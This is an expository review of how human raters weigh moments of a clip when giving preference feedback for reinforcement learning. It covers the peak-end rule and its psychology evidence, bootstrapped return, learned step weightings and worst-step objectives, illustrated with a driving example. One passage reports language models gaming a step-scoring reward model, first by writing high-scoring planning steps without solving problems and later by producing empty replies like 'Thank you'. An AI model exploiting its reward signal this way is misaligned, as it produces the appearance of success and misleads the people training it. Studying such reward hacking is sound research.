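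Their alternative is the *bootstrapped return*, which is the total reward in the clip plus the rater's own estimate of what will follow:

bootstrapped return = total reward + rater's estimate of the value of the last state

The algorithm learns the rewards and the estimates as two separate sets of numbers. A rater's mistaken belief in a shortcut ends up in the estimate for the left edge, and the reward stays correct. Partial return is the special case in which all the estimates are zero, so the method also works for raters who just add up rewards. Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated raters with the same goal, only one of whom believed in wrapping around. After about 15,000 comparisons for each rater, the learned rewards were off by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two researchers collected no ratings from people, but they cite a finding by Christiano and colleagues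 that rewards learned under partial return tend to reflect rewards still to come, which suggests that real raters look ahead.

Marklund and Van Roy also prove that the method recovers the rater's goals whatever the rater believes about the future. The proof assumes that the rater imagines a future in which the effects of any one clip eventually wear off. A fatal crash fits this assumption poorly, although they show that adding imaginary states to the model can accommodate some preferences that violate it.

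Bootstrapped return only separates out beliefs about what happens after the clip ends. The danger to the pedestrian was over by step 5, and both cars end in equally good positions. If the rater sees this, their estimates for the two final states are equal and cancel, which leaves the fast clip 8 points ahead.

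## The view that raters go by the worst moment and the end

Partial return and regret are both sums, so enough good or mediocre seconds can outweigh one bad one. But psychologists have found that people often don't judge a remembered experience by adding up its moments. If raters follow the peak-end rule, they judge a trajectory by its most intense moment and its last one, so a single frightening second can decide a comparison even when the rest of the drive is clear.

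### Snapshots instead of a film

The founding account is by the psychologists Barbara Fredrickson and Daniel Kahneman, whose *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (1993) compares two ways memory might store an episode. If memory worked like a film, people could replay it, and each part would count in proportion to how long it lasted, so the overall judgement would be a sum of felt values over time. If memory keeps only a few snapshots, it has no direct record of time, and people are more likely to average the snapshots.

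The weights in an average have to add up to one, so each new moment takes some weight away from the others. Adding a mildly unpleasant minute to a very unpleasant episode can therefore improve the overall judgement, even though it adds to the suffering. This can never happen with a sum. In the version that Fredrickson and Kahneman favour, most moments get no weight at all. The usual formula gives half the weight to each of two moments:

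peak-end score = ½ × (felt value of the most intense moment + felt value of the last moment)

Here "most intense" means furthest from neutral, in either direction.

The formula does not include length, which leads to *duration neglect*. Fredrickson and Kahneman define this as duration having little or no independent effect on how people later judge an episode. Length can still have an indirect effect, because a distressing film may get harder to bear as it goes on, and people then judge the experience as worse because its worst moment was worse. Fredrickson and Kahneman think that people know how long an episode lasted but that the striking moments come to mind first.

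Some of the earliest evidence comes from people judging someone else's experience, which is closer to what a rater does than judging their own. In a 1992 experiment by Varey and Kahneman, people read a series of discomfort ratings from 0 to 10, supposedly given by another person every five minutes. The peak and the end together accounted for 94% of the variation in their overall judgements, and duration added only 3%. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be less bad than 2-5-8, although it was the same episode with five more minutes of discomfort. Adding up the ratings gives 19 for the longer series and 15 for the shorter one, whereas averaging the peak and the end gives 6 and 8. However, these people were reading numbers, which is very different from watching a drive.

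### Film clips rated second by second

Fredrickson and Kahneman then asked people about their own experiences. In their first study, 32 students watched twelve test clips without plots. Six were pleasant, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and six were distressing, such as an amputation. Each student saw one version of each clip, either about half a minute long or about three times that length. While watching, the students moved a slider to show how good or bad they felt, and a computer recorded its position every second. After each clip, they marked on a 100-millimetre line how much pleasure or discomfort it had given them overall.

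The researchers then calculated how well different features of each clip predicted a student's overall ratings. In this table, 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

| Predictor of the overall rating | Pleasant clips | Distressing clips |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| End (last ten seconds) | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Peak plus end | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Duration | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Duration, after allowing for peak and end | 0.06 | −0.02 |

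The longer distressing clips got worse ratings, with an average discomfort of 65 against 55 for the shorter ones. But tripling the length raised discomfort by less than a fifth, and the slider showed that the students felt worse as the clips went on. Duration had almost no effect after allowing for this decline.

The ratings of two of the pleasant clips are harder to explain as a sum of moment-by-moment feelings. People rated the long versions of a film of waves and a film of a puppy lower than the short ones (45 against 51 for the waves). Yet the average slider position stayed positive throughout the waves film and until nearly the end of the puppy film, so adding pleasant seconds had made the whole film seem less pleasant.

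The evidence is weaker for the end than for the peak. On the distressing clips, the peak alone predicted ratings better than the peak and end together, and the end added almost nothing once the peak was known. The peak and end were also highly correlated (0.91), because Fredrickson and Kahneman had deliberately chosen clips with steady content. They found that the average feeling over each clip added no new information either. Steady clips are good for showing that duration counts for little, but they are poor for showing which moments count in something uneven, such as a drive with one dangerous second in ten.

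In a second study, 96 students ranked the clips at the end of the session, and only some of them knew in advance that they would. For the distressing clips, duration had a correlation of 0.24 with the rankings of students who knew and 0.12 with the rankings of those who didn't, but the difference was only marginally significant. People who rate AI systems know in advance that they will have to give a judgement, and they usually give it straight away. Length may therefore matter somewhat more to them than to people remembering everyday experiences.

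### Choosing more pain

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether people would act on such judgements. Thirty-two male students held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while a hidden pump slowly warmed the water to about 15°C. The warmer water was still unpleasant, but less so for most of them. Some students did the short trial first and others the long one. All of them expected a third trial, and the experimenter let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

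Of the 32 students, 22 chose the long trial, even though it involved more pain in total. It contained the same 60 seconds as the short trial and then another 30 unpleasant seconds.

The students had also reported their discomfort from moment to moment on a scale from 0 to 14. Their average rating was about 8.4 at 60 seconds in both trials, and it fell by 2.65 during the long trial's extra 30 seconds. If we treat the 60-second reading as the peak, the short trial has a peak-end score of about 8.4 and the long one about 7.0, so the long trial should leave the better memory.

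The rule also predicts which students would choose the long trial. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose it. The other 11 felt little or no improvement, so their two trials had about the same peak and the same end. Five of them chose the long trial and six chose the short one.

On average, the students judged correctly which trial had lasted longer, but this judgment had little to do with their choice. After comparing the durations, one of them muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." The researchers also call the choice a mistake. They doubt that anyone would have kept a hand in the water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds. In a repeat of the experiment without moment-by-moment reports, 24 of 37 people still chose the long trial.

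It is less clear whether the students were responding to the last moment or to the improvement that led up to it. Kahneman and colleagues accept that how quickly an experience improves or worsens also affects judgements. The same question arises for physical effort. Shadmehr (2013) describes an experiment in which people preferred producing a force that faded gradually to producing one that ended quickly, even though the gradual one lasted longer.

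### Patients in hospital

In a 1996 paper, Redelmeier and Kahneman studied pain in 154 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible instrument, and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up stones inside the body. The colonoscopy patients reported their pain every minute and later rated the total.

*Back to Bentham?*, by Kahneman and colleagues, reports that for colonoscopy, the average of peak and end correlated at 0.67 with patients' overall ratings. The length of the procedure correlated at only 0.03 with those ratings, although it varied widely around a mean of 23 minutes.

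For 53 patients in the study, an observer estimated the pain every minute in place of the patient, and the peak-end average of these estimates predicted the patients' own later ratings about as well (0.71). The doctors also judged each patient's discomfort and said whether more anaesthetic should have been used. Their answers about anaesthetic had almost no relation to how long the procedure had taken. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that the doctors applied the same rule as the patients. This makes it more plausible that a person watching a car would too, but the doctors were judging how much someone had suffered, while someone rating a drive has to judge how well the car behaved.

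*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a randomised trial with 682 patients that tested whether the ending itself changes the memory. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument motionless in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This made the procedure about a minute longer on average. Patients didn't know which group they were in.

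| | Usual procedure | Prolonged procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain (0 to 10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Overall discomfort, rated afterwards (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |

The gentler ending made patients remember the procedure as less uncomfortable. The peak-end formula gives 5.3 for the usual procedure and 4.85 for the prolonged one, a gap of 0.45, close to the observed gap of 0.5. We shouldn't read much into this match, because patients rated pain and overall discomfort on different scales.

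In the same trial, average pain predicted the overall ratings better (0.56) than the worst pain (0.44) or the final pain (0.33), which also counts against the rule. A plain average also ignores length and makes 2-5-8-4 slightly better than 2-5-8 (4.75 against 5). The founding experiments are therefore stronger evidence that people don't add up moments than that they go by the peak and the end in particular. Fredrickson (2000), in *Extracting meaning from past affective experiences*, calls the evidence for the rule "robust, but qualified".

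Prolonging the procedure had a small effect on whether patients returned. Over about five years, 53% of those who had the prolonged procedure came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the procedure and what the doctor had found. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, calls the return rates significantly higher without mentioning the adjustment, and also cites a recent meta-analysis in which the peak mattered more than the end.

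### The close call under the peak-end rule

In the driving example, the fast clip's most intense moment is the close call, which has a felt value of −6, and its last second has a felt value of +1. Its peak-end score is (−6 + 1) / 2 = −2.5. Every second of the slow clip has a felt value of 0.2, so its score is 0.2. The slow clip scores 2.7 points higher, and the rater chooses it with probability 0.94.

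Regret also favoured the slow clip, with probability 0.88, but the two models respond very differently when the fast clip changes:

| Version of the fast clip | Sum of felt values | Peak-end score | Chance that a peak-end rater picks the slow clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | −2.5 | 0.94 |
| Close call lasts three seconds | −11 | −2.5 | 0.94 |
| Close call comes in the last second | 3 | −6 | 0.998 |
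| Ten more seconds of clear road in both clips | 13 | −2.5 | 0.94 |

With ten more seconds of clear road, raters who go by total reward, felt sum or regret almost always choose the fast clip. The extra seconds don't change a peak-end rater's choice, which is desirable when the rater's job is to notice danger.

A rater who goes by the worst moment and the end gives the same score when a close call lasts three times as long. A second, equally frightening close call wouldn't change the score either, unless it came at the very end. This rater's scores can show that a clip contained something dangerous, but not how long the danger lasted or how often it occurred.

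Timing, however, matters a lot. Moving the close call to the last second makes it both the peak and the end, so the score falls to −6 although the driving is no more dangerous. Cutting the original clip off right after step 4 has the same effect. An algorithm that models the rater as adding up rewards would have to account for the lower rating in some other way.

The choice between the peak-end formula and a plain average also matters here, though it made little difference for the steady film clips. The average felt value is 0.3 for the fast clip and 0.2 for the slow one, so a rater who averages would choose the fast clip 52% of the time.

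All of this assumes that the fright still counts once the rater knows that nobody was hurt. Fredrickson and Kahneman warn that hope and fear are harder to deal with when people judge an episode after learning how it turned out. In an experiment they describe, people who joined an unusually short simulated queue felt hopeful for quite a while, even if it moved slowly. When they gave up on a quick ending, their mood turned sharply negative, and their overall ratings reflected only this disappointment. If relief cancels fear the way disappointment cancelled hope, the close call may no longer count as the peak. Every other second of the fast clip has a felt value of +1, so the clip's score would rise to +1 and the rater would prefer it.

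### Why a few moments might dominate

In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people build a "representative moment" and judge the whole episode by it. They compare it to a collage because it combines several moments. This idea describes the pattern but doesn't explain why people include some moments and leave out others. Two computational accounts offer explanations.

#### Working memory

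Lim, Yoon and colleagues (2020), in *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory*, look for the explanation in working memory, the limited amount a person can hold in mind at once. They asked 66 men to rate pictures of women for attractiveness, and then their overall satisfaction with sequences of four, seven and up to 100 pictures. After each sequence of four, the men saw one of the pictures again and had to say where it had appeared. Individual accuracy ranged from 55% to 95%.

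The model that fitted the ratings best combined two processes. In the first, only pictures within a recent window count, with weights that depend on how much the person liked them. In the second, each picture's influence fades as new ones arrive, at a rate that also depends on how much the person liked it. Recent pictures therefore count because they are still in memory, and a striking one can still count after it has left the window. On this account, the peak-end pattern is largely a by-product of forgetting. The men's fading rates were also related to their scores on the memory test, as the account predicts.

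Peaks and ends should then matter less when a rater can keep the whole clip in mind. This fits the results for four-picture sequences, where the plain average predicted satisfaction best, followed by the peak-end formula, the peak alone and the end alone. Raters may judge a two-second clip of an Atari game more like a four-picture sequence than like a colonoscopy.

The experiment involved nothing unpleasant, however, so it can't show whether a frightening moment stays in memory in the same way. Lim and colleagues also define the peak as the highest rating in the sequence, which is reasonable for pictures that vary in attractiveness. For the fast drive, the peak under their formula would be one of the +1 seconds, not the close call.

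#### A peak bias in artificial learners

In *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias*, Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026) found a similar preference for peaks in a neural network and suggested that human peak-end effects may come from a similar way of learning.

Their explanation depends on how an agent learns state values. When a reward is larger than the agent predicted, the agent raises its estimate for the state it has just left. Earlier states may also have contributed to the reward. An *eligibility trace* is a fading record of the states the agent has passed through, so one surprise can correct the estimates for all of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 controls the fading. At λ = 0 only the most recent state gets the correction, and at λ = 1 the correction reaches back through the whole episode, reduced only by the discount factor.

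Veselý and colleagues had a small network evaluate two ten-step paths. The steady path gave a reward of 2 at every step. The other gave 10 at step 3, 6 at step 10 and nothing at the other steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, the steady path is worth 16.05 at the start and the other 12.81. But when λ was between about 0.15 and 0.50, the network valued the path with the peak more highly. The peak-end formula makes the same error, scoring that path 8 and the steady one 2.

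The bias appeared when the network learned by stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size, which makes each correction proportional to the error. According to Veselý and colleagues, the reward of 10 causes such a large correction that it disturbs weights the network also uses for other states. The bias disappeared when they used RMSprop, which shrinks unusually large corrections by dividing each correction by a running average of the size of recent ones. They conclude that adaptive optimisers in general prevent the problem, but they show results only for RMSprop. Adaptive optimisers are already standard in deep reinforcement learning, so the bias may rarely arise in practice.

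The parallel with people is loose. The experiment used one small network and one pair of paths, and the peak always came at step 3. The training formula also multiplies the error at each successive step by another factor of λ. With λ = 0.3, the last step has about 0.00002 of the weight of the first, so the network learns almost nothing from the ending. The result therefore can't explain why people care about endings.

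This weighting may account for the preference by itself. Rewards over the first three steps total 10 on the path with the peak and 6 on the steady one, so a network that learned mainly from early steps would score the path with the peak higher even without any special sensitivity to large rewards. Moving the peak to step 8 would be a simple test of this.

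## The view that the weighting should be learned from the ratings

Partial return, regret and the peak-end rule each fix in advance how a rater combines the moments of a clip. Some researchers prefer to learn from the ratings how much each moment counted. If raters add up the moments, the fitted model should end up adding too, and if one bad second decides their verdict, the model should give that second most of the weight.

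An algorithm that learns the weighting from ratings still has to assume something about how the score depends on the trajectory. Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, let a clip's score be almost any function of the whole trajectory. They note that without further restrictions, the number of samples needed to find the best policy may grow like A^H, where A is the number of actions and H the number of steps. With three actions, A^H is about 59,000 for ten steps and 3.5 billion for twenty. Practical methods therefore restrict how the past can affect the score.

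### A clip as a bag of steps

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, borrow from a field that studies labels on groups. In multiple-instance learning, each label applies to a whole "bag" of items, and the algorithm has to work out what each item contributed. Here the clip is the bag, the steps are the items and the rater's score is the label. Early and colleagues add a hidden state h, a running summary of what has happened so far:

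score = sum over steps of R(state, action, h), with h updated at every step

The same action can now earn different rewards depending on what came before it. The score is still a sum of rewards, but it can reproduce rules that aren't sums, such as the peak-end rule. For the fast drive past the pedestrian, suppose h records the most intense felt value so far and the latest one. The peak-end score is 1 for the first three steps, −6 at the close call and −2.5 from step 5 onward. If each step's reward is the change in that score, the rewards are +1, 0, 0, −7, +3.5 and then five zeros, which add up to the final peak-end score of −2.5.

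Early and colleagues learn h with an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and learns what to keep in memory. They tested it on five simulated tasks in which the reward depended on something missing from the state. In one of them, treasure was worth nothing until the agent had collected a key, but the state showed only the agent's position. A model without memory predicted the total reward with a mean squared error of 7.76, compared with 0.39 for the LSTM version that did best overall.

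In these tests, software rather than people supplied the exact total for every trajectory, which is much more informative than a comparison. The LSTM did tolerate label errors well. On nearly every measure, at least 30% of the labels had to be swapped before it performed as badly as the memoryless model with correct labels.

The agent needs the memory too, since it can't plan sensibly without knowing whether it has the key. Early and colleagues therefore pass the learned hidden state to the agent along with the ordinary state.

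### A weight for every step

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, use a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. For each step, it computes a reward r from everything up to that point and an importance weight w from the whole clip:

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H

The weights come from an operation called attention. Each step divides a total of 1 among all the steps in the clip, and a step's weight is the average share it receives. The weights add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average.

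Suppose the rewards in the two drives equal the felt values. Equal weights give the plain average, which narrowly favours the fast clip. Raising the weight of the close call from 0.1 to 0.12 puts the slow clip ahead, and a weight of 0.5 gives the fast clip −2.5, the same score the peak-end rule gives.

Kim and colleagues rated the clips themselves, making between 100 and 1,000 comparisons per task. They then used the learned rewards to train agents on recorded data and compared the results with those of two models that weight all steps equally. In this table, the robot arm scores are success rates in percent, and the others are on a scale where 100 is expert performance.

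| Tasks | Equal weights, no memory | Equal weights, with memory | Preference Transformer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Walking and hopping | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The advantage is large in the mazes and small for the robot arm. In two example clips from a maze, the weights spiked when the simulated ant turned towards the goal or flipped onto its back, so the model seems to pick out moments that a person would notice.

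But Preference Transformer also did well when software generated the preferences by adding up rewards with equal weights. Kim and colleagues suggest that using the history gives the agent a reward that is easier to learn from. A better agent is therefore weak evidence that raters weight moments unequally.

The weights also make the size of a penalty ambiguous. If every other second has a reward of +1, the fast clip scores −2.5 when the close call has a reward of −6 and a weight of 0.5, but also when it has a reward of −34 and a weight of 0.1. Ratings of other clips may narrow this down. The agent trains on the rewards alone, so the penalty it receives for a close call depends on which combination of reward and weight the network happens to learn.

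### Models since 2025

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a successor to Preference Transformer that takes its weights from a network trained to predict what happens next. This provides some information about which states matter before the model is trained on any ratings.

*PrefMoE* provides better evidence about real raters, because it uses labels from 100 crowdworkers for its walking and maze tasks. Agents trained on rewards from a transformer that reads the history averaged 77.4 on the walking tasks, against 60.7 for agents trained with a memoryless reward model. In the mazes, the averages were 48.6 and 25.6. Both models add up their rewards with equal weights, so the gain doesn't depend on importance weights. The history doesn't always help. On a task where a robot closes a window, the memoryless model did better by one percentage point.

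*PrefMoE* then replaces part of the transformer with four "experts" and learns how to mix them for each clip. This raised the averages to 84.3 and 55.0. On the walking tasks, the change made almost no difference when the labels came from ten people, but a large difference when they came from 100. That suggests raters differ in what they respond to. If some raters fail a drive for a single near miss and others barely notice it, a single learned weighting will give the near miss a mild penalty that matches neither group's judgment.

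Other recent work lets feedback depend on earlier events but doesn't test this on people. Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, learn from one score per episode, which may depend on everything that happened in it. They tested the method in simulated grid worlds. In practice they search only for policies that ignore the past, because the full search soon becomes too large. *RLAF* (2025) generates its preferences with an automaton, a small state machine that tracks whether the agent has done things in the right order.

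### A bias or a value?

These models can learn that the past affected a rating, but not why. Early and colleagues point out that the hidden state could be a fact about the world that only the rater can see or something in the rater's mind, and that the two are mathematically equivalent for the learner. For example, a reward of −7 at the close call is equally consistent with a rater whose memory exaggerates the fright and one who has thought about it and believes that one near miss is enough to fail a drive.

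A designer has to choose between these readings, because they call for different training. Early and colleagues ask in a footnote whether an agent should maximise the rewards with or without the rater's bias, and leave the question to others. By default, their agent receives rewards that add up to the rater's verdict, including any bias, whereas the agent of Kim and colleagues receives rewards with the weights removed. Removing the weights is reasonable if they describe how the rater misremembered the clip, but it throws away information if they describe what the rater cares about.

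The case for calling the peak-end weighting an error starts from the cold-water experiment, in which most students chose more pain. A similar problem arises if we train a car on the peak-end rewards above. Suppose it has a second, equally frightening close call at step 7. The rewards for steps 7 and 8 are −3.5 and +3.5, so the second close call doesn't lower the total reward. The training would give a car that had already frightened one pedestrian no incentive to slow down for the next, and probably no one would defend this as a safety standard. On this view, the remedy is to recover the felt value of each moment and add these values up, so that two close calls count for −12.

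The case for calling the weighting a value is that good moments don't always compensate for bad ones. Nine seconds of careful driving do not make up for nearly hitting someone, and nine correct steps do not make a proof valid if the tenth is false. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) separates two goals that summing conflates: the expected number of correct steps and the probability that every step is correct. A system that makes exactly one mistake in every ten-step proof averages nine correct steps but never produces a valid proof. Another system that gets every step right in half its proofs and every step wrong in the rest averages only five correct steps, yet half of its proofs are valid.

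"Correcting" a rater towards the sum of felt values can also make the verdict worse. That sum favours the fast clip. But the average rewards, which allow for the risk of a collision, total 0 for the fast clip and 2 for the slow one, so the peak-end rater was right to pick the slow clip. Adding up felt values works only if the rater reacts to each moment in proportion to the risk, and here the rater reacted too weakly, giving −6 to a moment worth −9 on average.

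Still, the argument from safety supports only part of the peak-end rule. It justifies weighting the worst moment heavily, but it doesn't justify counting the last second more than the fourth or ignoring how many close calls there were. A designer could reasonably keep the emphasis on the worst moment and treat the rest of the rule as error.

### Training on the worst step

If only the worst moment matters, an agent can optimise it directly. Researchers first explored the opposite case, where only the best moment counts. In *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning*, Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues (2020) trained agents to maximise the highest reward along a trajectory, because a search for new drugs needs one excellent molecule, however poor the others are. In *To the Max*, Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024) found that a similar objective helped in tasks where an agent has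 to reach a goal. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) derives learning rules for sums, averages, maximums and other ways of combining rewards, and shows that different ways of combining them can favour different policies even in a toy problem.

For danger, the relevant quantity is the minimum. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows how to turn it into an ordinary sum by including the worst value so far in the state. After the first step, each step's reward is minus the amount by which it falls below that value, or zero if it doesn't. The felt values of the fast clip then give rewards of +1, 0, 0, −7 and six zeros, for a total of −6. The ending no longer matters, but a second close call of the same severity still adds no penalty.

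Control engineers use a worst-moment definition of safety in *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*. They first define a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest pedestrian minus the smallest acceptable distance. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the value of a state as the lowest margin the system will ever reach from there if it acts as well as possible against the worst disturbances. A near miss therefore lowers this value. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) applies the approach to cars.

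Learning such a value by trial and error usually requires a discount factor γ, so that repeated updates settle down. Leaving out the disturbances, a common form is

V(state) = (1 − γ) × g(state) + γ × min(g(state), V(best next state))

Discounting can make the value positive for a state that leads to danger. Suppose the margin is now 4 metres but will inevitably fall to −0.3. With γ = 0.9 and a correct value for the next state, the formula gives 0.4 − 0.27 = +0.13, so the current state looks safe. The error shrinks as γ approaches 1. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, calls the usual version a good approximation but not an exact solution. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes an update that keeps the boundary between safe and unsafe states correct.

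In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained language models to solve maths problems by maximising either the sum of the scores for a solution's steps or an approximation of the lowest score. The scores came from a separate model trained on people's judgements of individual steps. Training with the sum collapsed by the 25th update, because the language model learned to write high-scoring planning steps without solving anything. Training with the approximate minimum stayed stable for 200 updates and raised the average benchmark result from 39.5 to 49.3.

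By update 270, however, the language model had learned to exploit another flaw in the scoring model, which gave high scores to empty or irrelevant replies such as "Thank you". Rewarding correct final answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3.

Scoring a trajectory by its minimum reward leaves a similar loophole in the driving example. The best policy slows down only at step 4, so its lowest reward is 0.2, but a car that crawls the whole way has the same lowest reward. Speeding up again after step 4 doesn't improve the score. It therefore makes more sense to apply the minimum to a safety margin and keep a sum for progress, much as constrained methods keep cost separate from reward.

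Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, combine a learned weighting with a built-in emphasis on the worst step. Their model estimates the probability p that a solution has gone wrong by each step, but learns only from whether the final answer was correct. Using just the highest probability failed because the model learned to judge only the last step. They instead average the probabilities, weighting each step in proportion to e^(p/α), so that a small α gives a result close to the maximum and a large α gives one close to the plain average. If we apply this to a ten-second drive with p = 0.9 in one second and 0.1 in the other nine, the plain average is 0.18, the maximum is 0.9, and α = 0.2 gives 0.79.

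The method scored 40.2 on a benchmark for finding the first error in a solution, while the best other method trained without human step labels scored 38.1. So one label per trajectory can help to locate a bad step. But the labels came from checking answers, which doesn't depend on anyone's memory or values.

### Telling the two readings apart

More ratings of the same kind can't show whether a rater's emphasis on one second is an error or a value. One test would be to have raters watch a clip again, with a timeline that shows every moment, and give a new score. The new score should move towards the total if the first reflected poor memory, and stay the same if it reflected a considered standard. Some raters should score the clip twice without the timeline, since, as *PrefMoE* points out, the same person may label the same pair differently on another occasion. Watching again could also affect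 the new score because the rater now knows that the pedestrian will be fine and may find the close call less frightening.

Edited clips would help separate the parts of the peak-end rule. If raters give a drive a worse score when an equally dangerous close call comes in the last second rather than the fourth, the difference is hard to defend as a judgement about safety. If adding a second close call leaves the score unchanged, researchers could show the rater both scores and ask whether they should stand. A rater who sees the consequences and still insists that one near miss fails the drive has given a good reason to treat that rule as a value, though people may also defend an earlier answer just to seem consistent.

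Asking raters for reasons gives less information about the weighting. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to predict both which clip raters prefer and the reasons they give. A reason such as "passed too close" would help find the dangerous second, but it wouldn't show how much that second should count. The method also favours rewards that are small and change little from step to step. That is sensible for smooth movement, but it would tend to shrink a sharp penalty lasting only one second.

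## Does the peak-end pattern hold for people who watch and compare clips?

Most of the evidence for the peak-end rule comes from people who judged how an experience had felt, such as holding a hand in cold water or watching a distressing film. Someone who rates a driving agent watches it for a few seconds, probably feels little, and judges how well it drove. Whether the rule applies to this rater depends on how well it holds outside the original experiments and on which features of those experiments produced it.

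### A strong rule with an equally strong rival

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes from earlier research. On average, the peak and end of an experience correlated at 0.58 with people's overall evaluation of it (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66), so they account for about a third of the variation in overall evaluations. The peak and end predicted evaluations better than the beginning, the least intense moment, the trend or the variability did, and duration had essentially no effect. An earlier analysis, *A Meta-analysis of the Peak-End Rule and its Boundary Conditions* (Alaybek, 2020), found almost the same correlation (0.57).

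But the average of all the moments did about as well as the peak and end. So the wider research, like the founding experiments, is evidence against the idea that people add up moments, but it doesn't favour the peak-end rule over an average.

The peak and the average are hard to separate because a film with a horrible peak tends to have a horrible average as well. *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* (Schäfer, Zimmermann and Sedlmeier, 2014) describes an earlier study by Rozin and colleagues in which people rated the intensity of short musical extracts from moment to moment and then overall. The overall ratings correlated at 0.82 with the peak, 0.81 with peak and end together, and 0.80 with the average. Peak and end together were the best predictor for only 3 of the 20 listeners.

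Schäfer and colleagues tried to separate the two rules by choosing music with pronounced peaks and troughs. They played 11 unfamiliar songs to 54 students, who rated the intensity of their emotions throughout and then gave each song an overall rating. The average intensity had the most influence on the overall rating, but the peaks and the end still added substantially. This suggests that every moment counts, with extra weight on the peaks and the end. Karlsson-Larsson, Asutay and Västfjäll (2026), in *Affective integration in climate change communication*, report a similar result from earlier work with emotional pictures, where an average that gave extra weight to the peak and the end predicted feelings better than a plain average.

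Such a compromise would make raters only mildly sensitive to a one-second danger. If a rater gives the close call twice the weight of any other second, the fast clip in the driving example averages −0.27 and the slow clip 0.2. The rater then picks the slow clip 62% of the time, compared with 48% under a plain average and 94% under the peak-end rule.

The end effect is the more doubtful half of the peak-end rule. Psychologists have reproduced the usual end effects and found evidence that other processes cause them, so a moment may not count more just because it comes last. In ordinary life, people also learn from the ending how things turned out, which is a good reason to give it weight. But a training clip often stops at an arbitrary point, so the rater may learn no more from its last second than from any other.

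### Experiences that mix good and bad

Many of the classic experiments used steady experiences, unlike a drive with one dangerous second. *From Experience to Memory* (Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues, 2019) tested the rule on a more varied experience. Forty students watched a virtual reality film of about 14 minutes from an android's viewpoint. Two scientists wake the android and celebrate, but one then kills the other and unplugs the android, which ends the film.

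The students retold the story and rated how they had felt overall on a scale from 1 (negative) to 9 (positive). They then rated each part of their own retelling, about 11 parts per person. Around a week later they gave another overall rating. The table shows how much of the variation in overall ratings each measure explained on its own.

| Measure | Straight afterwards | About a week later |
|---|---|---|
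| Most positive moment | 42% | 24% |
| Average of all parts | 29% | 46% |
| Most positive moment and end, averaged | not significant | 29% |
| End | not significant | not significant |
| Most negative moment | not significant | not significant |

Raters of AI systems usually answer straight away, so the first column is the relevant one. It supports an effect of the peak but not of the end. The peak that mattered was the best moment of the film, which counts against the idea that the worst moment dominates. On average, the students rated their worst moment 2.4 and the ending 3.8, yet they rated the whole experience 5.9, on the positive side of neutral. Averaging the worst moment and the end gives 3.1, far below that overall rating.

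With 40 students and a strict threshold for significance, this study could easily have missed a moderate effect of the worst moment. The students were also reporting how fiction had made them feel, whereas safety raters are instructed to look for faults. But the result shows that one very bad scene doesn't automatically decide an overall judgement.

The peak-end rule seems to fit longer experiences even less well. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2009 study by Talya Miron-Shatz in which people in three national samples divided a day into episodes and rated each one. The average feeling, weighted by how long each episode lasted, best predicted how people evaluated the day, and the end of the day hardly mattered. Peaks contributed mainly when people made a comparative judgement. That exception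 could be important for AI training, where raters mostly compare, although evaluating one's own day is very different from choosing between two clips.

Li, Yi and colleagues cite similar results for other everyday experiences. Average feeling best predicted how happily people remembered holidays of 2 to 16 days, and peaks and ends had little effect on how people remembered meals. The researchers conclude that the peak-end rule performs best relative to averaging when an episode is emotionally intense and divides clearly into parts. A near miss in traffic is a distinct event, but it may not be intense for someone who watches it on a small screen after many other clips that day.

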